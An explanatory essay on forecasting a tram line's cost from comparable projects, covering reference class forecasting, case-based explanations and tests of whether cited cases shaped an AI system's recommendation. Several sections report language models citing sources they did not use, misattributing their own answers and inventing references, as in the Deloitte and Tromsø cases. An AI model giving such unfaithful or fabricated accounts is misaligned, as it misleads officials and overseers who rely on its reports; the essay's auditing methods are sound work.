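*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes its adjustments from an AI model instead of fixed rates. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The model has learned to predict an outcome, such as the price of a house, from a set of features. The method starts with a comparable house and its real sale price. It changes one feature to match the subject house, uses the model to estimate how much that change is worth, and adds the amount to the price. It repeats this one feature at a time until the adjusted house has all the features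 of the subject.

The simpler alternative in their study is *linear adjustment*. It uses a technique called LIME to fit a straight line to the model's predictions around the comparable, then extends that line to the subject. The slope may be accurate near the comparable but badly wrong further away. The stepwise method instead fits a chain of short straight segments, so the slope can change along the way as the model's predictions do.

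Many such chains are possible, so the fitting procedure minimises a weighted sum of five penalties:

> L = λ_F L_F + λ_S L_S + λ_D L_D + λ_M L_M + λ_E L_E

- **Faithfulness (F)** penalises any gap between the chain and the model's own predictions.
- **Sparsity (S)** penalises steps that change many features at once.
- **Disjointness (D)** penalises changing the same feature more than once.
- **Monotonicity (M)** penalises a feature or a price that goes up and then back down.
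- **Evenness (E)** penalises a mixture of very large and very small price steps.

The last four make the chain easier to read but usually make the first somewhat worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a range of weights using house-price data and chose 10 for sparsity and disjointness and 1 for monotonicity and evenness.

They then compared four formats. One showed unadjusted comparables with a similarity-weighted average, and another fitted a linear regression through the comparables. The other two adjusted each comparable, either linearly or in steps, before averaging. They tested the formats on house sales in King County, Washington, using one to eight comparables. Stepwise adjustment came closest to both the real prices and the model's predictions, and its adjusted comparables differed least from one another. Linear adjustment came second, and regression did about as badly as no adjustment.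 Data on salaries and building energy use showed similar trends. All four formats became more accurate with more comparables and with closer ones.

The agreement with the model is less surprising, because the method fits its chain to the model's predictions. The smaller error against real prices matters more, but it depends on having a good model. The house price model was trained on 80% of a large set of sales and was still wrong by $107,800 on average. A city with 60 tram lines would have far less training data, and a stepwise path through a poor model only reproduces the model's mistakes in more detail.

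### The experiment with 330 people

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the formats help people. They recruited 330 participants online and gave each person one of the four formats and one subject, either house prices or software developers' salaries. Participants practised on four cases and saw the right answer after each. They then used between one and four comparables to estimate further values without feedback. For each estimate, they gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the real value. The researchers took the midpoint of the range as the estimate and its width as a measure of confidence.

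People who saw stepwise adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than people who saw the other formats. Linear adjustment did not beat unadjusted comparables on either measure, though the researchers had expected it to. This casts some doubt on appraisers' usual practice of adjusting by a fixed rate per square foot, which is also linear. However, appraisers base their rates on market data and experience, while the rates in the experiment came from LIME.

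Participants' error fell with a second comparable, did not change significantly with a third, and rose with a fourth. The calculated estimates in the modelling study had kept improving as comparables were added, so the rise came from how participants used them. A planning system could calculate its forecast from many comparables and still show only two or three of them.

Because every participant saw comparables, the results can be used to rank the four formats but not to show that people estimate better with comparables than without them. The researchers also supplied the comparables, whereas finding them is much of the work on a tram line. Participants' ratings of how easy the formats were to use did not differ significantly, so a city that asked its staff which format they preferred might not learn which one made them more accurate.

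Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real-estate professionals, who liked seeing one feature change at a time because it matched how they work. One warned that the imaginary houses along the way have no market price, so building each step on the last may add uncertainty. Another said that a very large adjustment suggests the comparable isn't similar enough, which would be a good rule for tram lines too.

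### A worked example with two houses

A screen from the study shows the method applied to a small, 106-year-old house with two comparables. The adjustments account for the differences between each comparable and the subject house, and the figures contain small rounding differences.

| | House 1 | House 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | $600.0k | $710.0k |
| Bathrooms | none | +$3.1k |
| Living area | −$76.8k | −$98.7k |
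| Condition | +$2.8k | none |
| Distance to downtown | +$44.8k | +$47.9k |
| Adjusted price | $570.7k | $662.3k |
| Weight by similarity | 46% | 54% |

The estimate is 0.46 × 570.7 + 0.54 × 662.3, or $620.2k. But the AI model predicted $504.6k for the same house. Anyone who justified the model's figure with these two sales would be citing evidence for a price $116k higher.

The gap has two sources. First, the model undervalued both comparables, predicting $554.4k for the house that sold for $600k and $630k for the one that sold for $710k. The method corrects for this because it starts from real sale prices, and the correction accounts for about $64k of the gap. In an earlier trial with 25 students, some participants noticed such patterns themselves and raised their estimates when the model had been too low on all the comparables.

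The other $51k or so arises because the steps do not add up to the differences the model predicts. The model's predicted value for the subject house is $49.8k less than for House 1 and $125.4k less than for House 2. The adjustments take off only $29.3k and $47.7k, so in this example the chain is far from the model it is supposed to follow.

The distance row also looks odd. House 1 is 2.39 miles from downtown and the subject is 2.34 miles away, so the estimate is adjusted by $44.8k for a difference of about 80 metres. An appraiser would want a reason for that, such as a main road or a school boundary between the two houses. Without the distance adjustments, the estimate would fall to about $574k. The stepwise layout at least lets a reader see the odd figure and object to it.

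The two sales are reasonable evidence for a price above the model's figure, and they give the owner a reason to ask why that figure is so low. They do not justify $504.6k. A planning system that prints comparables beneath a forecast should also print the forecast those comparables imply, and someone should have to explain any large difference between the two forecasts.

### Forecasting from a whole reference class

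These methods all build a forecast from a few cases. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed starting from the whole class of similar cases instead. They called this the *outside view*. In the *inside view*, by contrast, planners work through the details of their own project and imagine how it will unfold.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The expert had known all this when he wrote his first estimate, but he hadn't thought to use it. The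 team carried on anyway and finished in eight years.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for public works, called *reference class forecasting*. An analyst identifies a class of similar past projects, sets out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. For costs, the last step gives an *uplift*, a percentage to add to the estimate. The size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the client will accept. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) gives the rule as a formula:

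> Q(p) = inf{x : p ≤ P(X ≤ x)}

Q(p) is the smallest overrun x such that at least a share p of past projects overran by x or less. A client who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget sets p at 0.8.

The five tram lines show why the procedure needs a large class. Four of the five overran by 9% or less, so Q(0.8) is 9% and the budget would be €981m. If the city asked for 81% certainty, the formula would use the remaining line, which overran by 45%, and the budget would rise to €1,305m. With 60 lines, each would account for less than two percentage points of certainty, although the top of the distribution would still depend on a few projects with large overruns.

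In 2004 the UK Department for Transport adopted uplifts that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had calculated from past cost overruns, measured in constant prices. The class for roads contained 172 completed projects. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) applies the same method to 216 nuclear projects.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance |
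|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail, including trams | 40% | 57% |
| Nuclear | 67% | 202% |

The gap between the two columns matters as much as the figures themselves. The extra certainty adds 17 percentage points to the uplift for rail but triples it for nuclear projects, because the worst of those went so far over budget. Hydropower overruns also have a long tail. In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian dam, 52% of past projects overran by 40% or less, but a client who wanted 80% certainty would have to add 104% to the estimate.

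For the invented tram line, the rail uplifts give a budget of €1,260m for a 50% chance of staying within it and €1,413m for an 80% chance. Both are far above the €1,015m from the five comparables. Part of the difference may arise because the reference class mixes trams with metros and high-speed rail, and critics dispute the overrun data behind such figures. But a city that prefers the lower number would need to explain why its line will do so much better than rail projects in general. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only if the managers had evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the past projects' estimators did.

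The first recorded use of the uplifts was also on a tram. In 2004 the engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255m and added 25% for contingency and optimism, giving about £320m. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost and got £357m for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400m for an 80% chance. It said both figures were probably too low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made at the decision to build and Line 2 had not reached that stage. Edinburgh eventually opened a single line in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £776m. That line combined parts of two planned lines, so its cost doesn't show how accurate Arup's forecast was, but it doesn't support the promoter's estimate either.

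Some versions of the procedure leave more room for judgment. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the planner predicts where the new project will fall within the distribution, based on how it compares with the others. This lets useful information about the project back into the forecast, but also the planner's optimism. A manager who believes the project is in the best tenth of its class can end up with a forecast close to the original budget.

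### What UK guidance asks for

The *Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, requires planners to adjust explicitly for optimism at the outset by raising their estimates of costs and duration and lowering their estimates of benefits. The percentage adjustments should be based on the public body's own record, measured as the average difference between its forecasts and the outcomes, and on similar proposals by similar bodies. A body without such a record can use the generic percentages for each type of project in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*.

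The adjustment shrinks as planners deal with specific risks. If the city's 60 past lines averaged 25% over budget, it would start by adding €225m. If it then paid to survey the pipes under every street, and this removed a fifth of the risk, the adjustment would fall to €180m and the cost of the survey would be added to the core costs. The remaining €180m counts as contingency, which, under the guidance, the organisation should typically not hand to the project itself. This addresses Flyvbjerg's concern that contractors and managers tend to spend reserves simply because they are there.

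Adding the average historical error makes forecasts correct on average across many projects, but it doesn't show a city's chance of exceeding the budget on this one. The *Green Book* describes a P90 value for that purpose, the figure that only one in ten similar projects exceeds. Its example ranks comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive and picks the one at the 90th percentile. This works only if the roads are close to the same size. If the city ranked its 60 tram lines by total cost, the longest lines would be at the top, and the P90 value would mostly reflect length. Ranking them by percentage overrun avoids this problem.

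### Pulling a small group towards the average

The five comparables averaged 12.8% over budget, while all 60 lines in the case base averaged 25%. Lines like the new one may be easier to build on budget, which would explain some of the gap, but some of it is probably luck. When a group of projects does unusually well, luck is usually part of the reason, so later projects like them tend to land closer to the overall average. Statisticians call this *regression towards the mean*.

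With only five lines, luck could account for the whole gap. A standard 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about −10% to 36%, which easily includes 25%. (The calculation assumes a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the 45% line suggests that even this interval may be too neat.)

Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting in these terms, as moving the forecaster's best guess towards the average of the class and widening the range around it. For the tram line, the first part is a weighted average of two averages:

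> forecast = w × (average of the comparables) + (1 − w) × (average of the class)

If w is 0.5, the forecast overrun is 0.5 × 12.8% + 0.5 × 25%, or 18.9%.

| Weight on the five comparables (w) | Forecast overrun | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | €1,015m |
| 0.8 | 15.2% | €1,037m |
| 0.5 | 18.9% | €1,070m |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | €1,103m |
| 0 | 25.0% | €1,125m |

Every row is above €990m. The city can argue about the weight, but no weight produces a forecast that the new line will finish within 10%, even though four of the five comparable projects did.

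Equal weighting is only a placeholder, and the analyst can use the 60 past lines to estimate a better value of w. The analyst takes each finished line in turn, hides its outcome, has the system pick the five most similar lines from the rest, and records their average overrun. w should equal the share of the comparables' difference from the class average that also shows up in the line itself. If lines whose comparables were 10 points below average finished 5 points below average themselves, w should be 0.5. If they finished no better than other lines, w should be zero, and the similarity measure adds nothing to the forecast.

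The weight should also depend on the number of comparables. Under simple assumptions, w = n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of comparables and k is the variance of individual lines around the expected overrun for their kind, divided by the variance of that expected overrun across kinds. Suppose the standard deviations are 25 points for individual lines and about 11 points across kinds. The variances are then 625 and roughly 125, so k is about 5. Five comparables would get a weight of 0.5, and a single comparable only 0.17. Ten would get 0.67 if they were all as similar as the first five, which they usually aren't.

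In 2003 Magne Jørgensen and colleagues made a similar argument about software, where managers often estimate the effort for a new project from one or two past ones. They argued that if the chosen projects had unusually high or low productivity, the estimate should move towards the average, and further when the estimation method is less accurate. They tried this on several sets of project data and found indications that it improved the estimates. They also found that professionals already made some of this correction in their own estimates, though an experiment with students suggested that developers vary widely in how well they understand the need for it.

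The system drew its five lines from the 30 with design-and-build contracts, but the 25% average covers both kinds of contract. If the type of contract affects cost, the average for that class of 30 is a better figure to move the forecast towards. The most similar lines with separate contracts need the same calculation.

Whatever the city chooses, it should not add a standard 25% uplift on top. The 18.9% already includes the overruns of the whole class, so the uplift would count them twice.

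### How accurate such forecasts have been

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that forecasts for private-equity investments were better when they came from a reference class than from a few cases the decision maker already knew. The paper also tested forecasts of film revenues, and Lovallo describes part of that test's design in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*. The researchers collected ratings of how similar each film was to 40 others, based only on a poster and a line or two of description. Forecasts that combined these ratings with the logic of a reference class beat regression models. The results favour a large class over a short list of familiar cases, and suggest that similarity is still useful for weighting the cases within it. Films and investments suit this method better than tram lines do, because they number in the hundreds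 and produce results within a few years.

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports a similar exercise at a private-equity company, though it may not be the same one. A group forecast the return on one of its current investments by working through the steps needed to reach its targets, and the median forecast was about 50%. The group then filled in a table of similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double the return on those investments. The exercise illustrates the inside view, but the article doesn't report how the investment turned out, so we don't know whether the group's forecast or the one based on similar investments was right.

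Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a more structured use of analogies in 2007. They asked experts to predict the decisions that people had made in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and noted the outcome it suggested. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn their notes into a forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though such experts may be better forecasters anyway. Even so, a planning team can easily copy the fixed rule.

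The evidence closest to tram lines comes from a 2016 study by Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke, who used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with two standard project management methods. One was Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project thousands of times with randomly varying costs and durations. The other was earned value management, which projects the final result from progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

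*Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* predicts a firm's earnings from those of similar firms, and its forecasts were more accurate than those of popular regression models. It also offers a way to judge a single forecast in advance. A forecast was less likely to be accurate when the similar firms' later earnings were spread widely, as measured by the range covering the middle half of them. Planners could print the same range beside their own forecasts, but they would need a group larger than five. By the usual spreadsheet method, the middle half of the five tram overruns runs from 4% to 9%, which is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out the line that went 45% over.

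## Checking that the cited cases shaped the recommendation

Even if the five tram lines are good comparables and support a sensible forecast, the city doesn't yet know whether the system used them to make its recommendation. Some systems cannot produce a recommendation without the cases they cite, while others produce it first and look for cases afterwards.

### How closely the cases are tied to the output

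Cited cases are most closely tied to the recommendation in a *nearest-neighbour* system, which finds the stored cases most similar to the new one and bases its output on their outcomes. If the tram system works this way, it calculated its recommendation from the five lines, so listing them shows what the recommendation was based on. The same is usually true of other case-based reasoning systems, but not always. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, describe research by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh on hospital admission and discharge decisions, which explained the advice with a selected past case that was not necessarily the nearest one. A case selected because it explains the advice well is less directly tied to the calculation.

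A *prototype network* is a neural network that learns a small set of typical cases, called prototypes, during training and classifies each new case by its similarity to them, so its output depends on the prototypes by design. However, it computes similarity from learned features that an engineer may not be able to interpret. A prototype can also be a blend of many past lines, in which case the screen shows only the real line closest to the blend.

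The cited cases do not shape the recommendation when designers pair an ordinary neural network with a separate case retriever, which Gates and Leake call "twinning". Designers can tune the retriever to weight the same features as the network, which should make the cases more relevant, but the network would give the same answer with the retriever switched off.

*Training-data attribution* tries to measure a link of a different kind, namely how much each training record affected a trained network's output. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the network and compare the two outputs. For 60 tram lines, that means 60 short training runs. For millions of records it is hopeless, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017:

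> change in the prediction if case z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, and ∇L(z) describes how the error on case z changes with the network's internal parameters. H⁻¹ accounts for how tightly the rest of the data constrains those parameters, and ∇f describes how much the prediction depends on them.

The estimate assumes that training has settled at a stable minimum and that removing one case barely moves the parameters. Large networks often violate the first assumption, so the estimate can differ a lot from what retraining would show. Two nearly identical tram lines may also each score close to zero, because removing one leaves the other in the training data. An influential record also doesn't have to resemble the new project. For example, a line with a mistyped final cost could strongly influence the forecast and still be useless as a comparable.

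It is harder to tell whether the cited cases shaped a language model's recommendation. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software puts retrieved records into the model's prompt and asks for an answer with citations. Those records can shape the answer, but so can information stored in the model's parameters during training, and a citation can look the same in either case.

### Dodge's case against explaining by cases

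*Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) argues that designers should use similar cases to explain a system only if it is a nearest-neighbour system or close to one. Dodge told an interviewer that if designers explain any other kind of system this way, "you are lying to people".

The paper argues that users tend to rate case explanations poorly. It also argues that these explanations rely on the distance between cases, and that the same distance can matter more for some projects than for others. A change that would reverse the output for a project near the boundary between two predictions may have no effect on the output for a project far from it. Missing features make this worse, because two cases that look close on the recorded features may be far apart on the others.

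Dodge's third argument is that similar cases are too weak as evidence for the claim they have to support. Justifying a prediction with one or more similar cases that had the right outcome is "proof by example", a known fallacy. Sometimes the cases also contradict the prediction. In a 2019 study, Dodge and co-authors generated explanations for a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. One explanation was that the training set contained 10 people identical to the defendant, 6 of whom had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. The model could therefore predict that someone would reoffend when the explanation would be that 4 of 10 identical people had done so.

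This can happen because most models learn from all their training records, not only the identical ones. The prediction may even be right, since ten people are a small sample and the wider pattern could be a better guide. But then the ten people are not the reason for the prediction. The matching cases don't contradict the prediction in the other 84%, but that doesn't show that the model relied on them.

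The fourth argument is that the designers need access to the training data and permission to show it. A city can usually publish the cost of a finished tram line, but a contractor's own cost records may be confidential.

### Post-hoc cases as evidence

These arguments seriously weaken the causal claim that the cited cases produced the recommendation, but they weaken the evidential claim much less. Dodge holds that cases describe a decision without justifying it, and few readers would accept one favorable example as a justification. But a city choosing a contract isn't looking for proof. If 24 of 30 comparable design-and-build lines finished near budget, compared with 15 of 30 lines with separate contracts, the difference is relevant to the choice even if the system never used it.

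The 16% of explanations that are contradictory are also less of a problem when treated as evidence. A city that learns that only four of ten matching lines finished near budget has a good reason to question a forecast of success, even though the explanation doesn't show how the model produced that forecast.

This works only if the search can return cases whose outcomes contradict the system's prediction. Dodge describes three ways to pick neighbours: take every case within a fixed distance, take a fixed number of the nearest cases, or keep going until enough cases have a particular label. With the third method, a system that predicts success can collect five successes and leave out failures that were closer, so the cases match the prediction even when it is wrong.

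The wording must also make clear whether the cases were found before or after the recommendation. The city's report could read: "The system did not use these lines. We looked them up afterwards, and four of the five most similar finished within 10% of budget." A reader who wants to know about the system itself would learn more from what Dodge calls a sensitivity explanation, such as "With 40% of the track in streets instead of 80%, the system would have recommended separate contracts."

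### Citations that a language model adds afterwards

When a language model writes the justification, nobody may know whether the cases shaped the recommendation or the model added them afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if, in addition, the document was retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a retrieved page that gives the same answer. That citation is correct but not faithful, and the paper calls this process *post-rationalization*.

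To look for it, they tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite sources in its answers. The model first answered questions using Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took short phrases that it had cited a source for, pasted them into other passages and asked again. For instance, they might add "emperor penguin" to the end of a passage that didn't support the original answer. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

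The experiment measured how often a planted phrase could attract a citation, so it doesn't support treating 57% as the general rate of post-rationalised citations. It also lacked a control run to show how often the model would have cited the same passage with nothing planted. Other writers have since quoted the figure as a general rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, reports that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised.

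In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added the control, using a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a *Batman* television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

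The planted words attracted the citation for 9% to 15% of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on web text. The control mattered most when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers, but it had done so in 100% of the original ones, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words attracted the citation.

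Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for finding correct answers, and none was detectably more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results may have a less worrying explanation. A model told to answer from the passages may cite the altered one simply because the words are now there.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and recorded whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was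 not among the main drivers, so citing can run in parallel with answering. A tram system built this way might cite a line because its name appears in the question. But the experiment covered a single model and very short documents, so this is a possibility to test for rather than a finding about planning tools.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, come closest to the city's question of where the answer's content came from. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from its training.

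Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from training rather than from the passages. In one family of models, the share rose with size, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from training, about as often as to claims from the passages.

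These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the study gives no rates for models above 14 billion parameters. The rates also depend on how far the false date was from the true one. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century, because there is good reason to reject an absurd date.

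The same model drew 13.2% of its claims from training when it could produce the original value without any passages, compared with 2.9% when it could not. If this carries over to public works, a model is more likely to rely on its training when describing a famous overrun than a suburban tram line that few people wrote about, which suggests that planners should check the famous cases most carefully.

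A model's own account of which cases it used can be wrong. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) includes an example in which a model attributed its answer entirely to one paragraph, although removing any of the paragraphs changed the answer.

### Sources that do not exist

A language model can also cite a document or project that doesn't exist. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, critics pointed out in August 2025, the month after publication, that the report contained nonexistent references.

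BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government* says the report contained more than a dozen fake references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court ruling. A corrected version disclosed, as the original had not, that the consultants had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A notice on the page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the department updated the report again in February 2026.

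The references looked careful. One that a journalist questioned in an enquiry to DEWR had an author, a full title, a publisher, a year and the page numbers 47–9. The client's checks also missed the errors. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Finance Department told a Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media. Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract.

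DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* also lists benchmarking the Australian system against comparable programmes in other government agencies as one of its methods. The press reported errors in academic and legal references, not in those comparisons, but the same tools could just as easily generate a fictitious comparable project.

In a case closer to city planning, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools in 2025. A newspaper checked the proposal's 18 listed sources and could trace only seven, according to Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025). The proposal cited one professor for something he had never written. Officials admitted using AI to help draft the proposal, and the AI Incident Database records that the municipality suspended the plan.

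### Confirming that each project exists

The first test is to look up every cited project. If the system draws on a fixed case base, the city can automate part of this by requiring a record number with each citation and rejecting any number that isn't in the case base. Someone should then find each project in a source the system didn't supply, such as the owner's accounts or an audit report.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 40,529 academic citations against three scholarly databases. No register of tram lines is as complete, but checking a justification that cites five comparable projects takes only five searches.

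A record can name a real project and still get its details wrong. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a reference that cited a real paper but listed the wrong authors, and several checking tools accepted it. For each tram line, the checker should compare the contract type, opening date, budget and final cost with the independent source, and find out which budget the record uses. A line that finished 8% over a budget the city had already raised twice may have finished 40% over the original budget.

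Software that only tests whether a passage supports a sentence cannot replace comparing the figures. Abbas and colleagues tried four such checkers on their altered passages. None could usefully distinguish claims drawn from the passages from those drawn from training, even though the altered passages contradicted the claims from training.

The system calculates some figures, such as "four of the five", so they don't appear in any single record. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that stores the steps behind each figure and shows them when the reader points at the figure. With this feature, the system could list the five tram lines it counted, their overruns and the 10% limit.

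### Deleting the cited cases

The next test is to remove the cited cases, run the system again and see whether the recommendation changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the result as a difference between two probabilities:

> score = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

Here c is the claim, such as "choose design-and-build", and d is a cited document. The probabilities matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the city runs its system 20 times on the original records, and it recommends design-and-build 19 times. After the city deletes the five cited lines, the system recommends it 18 times out of 20. The score is 0.95 − 0.90, or 0.05, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

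The recommendation can stay the same after the city deletes the five design-and-build lines, even if those lines fully determined the original recommendation. Suppose the system recommends whichever contract had more successes among its five most similar lines. Originally, four of the five design-and-build lines finished within 10% of budget, against three of the five with separate contracts. When the city deletes the five design-and-build lines, the system retrieves the next five. If four of those also finished within 10% of budget, the count is still four to three and the recommendation doesn't change.

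The same thing happens when a language model has several records that agree. If one is deleted, the model can still use the others, and if all are deleted, it can still use what it learned in training. Abbas and colleagues scored deletion methods on how well they identified whether a claim came from training or from the passages, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Removing passages one at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. The correct labels came from their own replacement test, so the comparison depends on that test being correct.

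Faizan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *ProvenAI* that a document may shift a model's probabilities without changing the words it outputs, so a cited case can have a real effect even when the answer stays the same. If the probability of design-and-build falls from 95% to 60%, a system that always prints the likeliest answer will still print design-and-build. Repeated runs reveal the change only if the system samples its answers. Otherwise, the city would need to see the probabilities.

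A changed answer is more informative, provided the system is stable. Before deleting anything, the city should rerun the system on the original records, then again after changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the trams. If the recommendation changes in either run, a change after deletion is only weak evidence that the deleted material shaped it.

### Reversing their outcomes

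A better test keeps the same five lines but reverses their outcomes. The four that finished within 10% of budget become overruns, and the one that went 45% over becomes a success. The counting system now counts one success among the five design-and-build lines and three among the five with separate contracts, so it should switch its recommendation. A neural network with a separate case retriever would not switch, because its answer was computed without using the list.

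| | Successes: design-and-build | Successes: separate contracts | Counting system recommends | Network with separate retriever recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Design-and-build | Design-and-build |
| Cited lines deleted | 4 of 5 (next five lines) | 3 of 5 | Design-and-build | Design-and-build |
| Outcomes reversed | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Separate contracts | Design-and-build |

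Deletion gives the same result for both systems because it only removes evidence, and other evidence can fill the gap. Reversal distinguishes the systems because it keeps the same lines at the top of the list but makes them favor the other contract, so a system that relies on their outcomes has to respond.

Edits to a record should be consistent throughout. Abbas and colleagues at first changed values in the body of each passage but not in its title, so a model could read "2016" in a heading above text that now gave 2029. Correcting this cut the measured rate for one model from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a tram record, the editor would have to change the final cost, the percentage and any sentence praising the line for finishing on budget. The new figures should also be plausible. An overrun of 35% is a fair test, but the system may treat a record with a 900% overrun as an error.

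Well-known projects are a further problem because a language model may recognise that the altered outcome is false. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested gave the false value but also objected to the source. Such responses are sensible, and the city should count them separately. Replacing the names of famous lines with neutral labels in both the original and edited records makes these objections less likely.

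If the system's recommendation varies from run to run, the city can compare rates as before. If 19 of 20 runs recommend design-and-build on the original records and only 5 of 20 do so after the reversal, the difference of 0.70 is strong evidence that the recorded outcomes affect the recommendation. The city could then reverse one line at a time to see whether the result depends mainly on one of the five.

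If nothing changes, the explanation may be false or only incomplete. The neural network in the table may have learned from the same five lines during training, along with the other 55. To test that, the city would have to retrain the network with those five outcomes reversed, then retrain it with five others reversed instead and compare the effects. A system might also reasonably give more weight to the record of all 60 lines than to the five best matches, in which case the city should ask for an explanation that cites all 60.

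## Checking for hidden differences between the projects

Even if reversing the outcomes of the five cited lines changes the tram system's recommendation, the city still doesn't know why four of them finished near budget. If the reason is something the records omit and the new line lacks, the city could sign the same kind of contract and get a very different result.

### How a hidden condition misleads

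A *hidden condition* is a circumstance that affected a past outcome but is missing from the record or from the similarity measure. It misleads when it helped a past project and the subject project lacks it. Suppose one past city had a mayor who rang the contractor every week. If the line would have finished on budget anyway, her calls are irrelevant. If they kept the work on track and the new city's mayor is just as persistent, the forecast will be about right, although nobody will know why. It goes wrong if the calls mattered and nobody in the new city will make them. (A condition that harmed a past line, such as a strike, makes the new line look riskier than it is.)

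Project records leave out some conditions. A completion report gives the length of the line and its final cost, but may not mention that the project director had already built two others. No change to the software can recover such a fact, so somebody has to ask the people who worked on the project.

Other conditions are in the project reports but not in the similarity measure. For example, it might be recorded on page 40 of a report that the gas company moved its mains before construction, while the case base has columns only for length, street share, contract and cost. An analyst can fix this by reading the reports and adding columns, but must again choose which features to include.

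A condition can also be the same for every past project and different now. Suppose a national law made utility companies pay for moving their own pipes, and parliament repealed it last year. All 60 past lines benefited from the law, so comparing them with each other can't show that it mattered. The analyst can find such a condition only by asking what has changed since the comparables opened.

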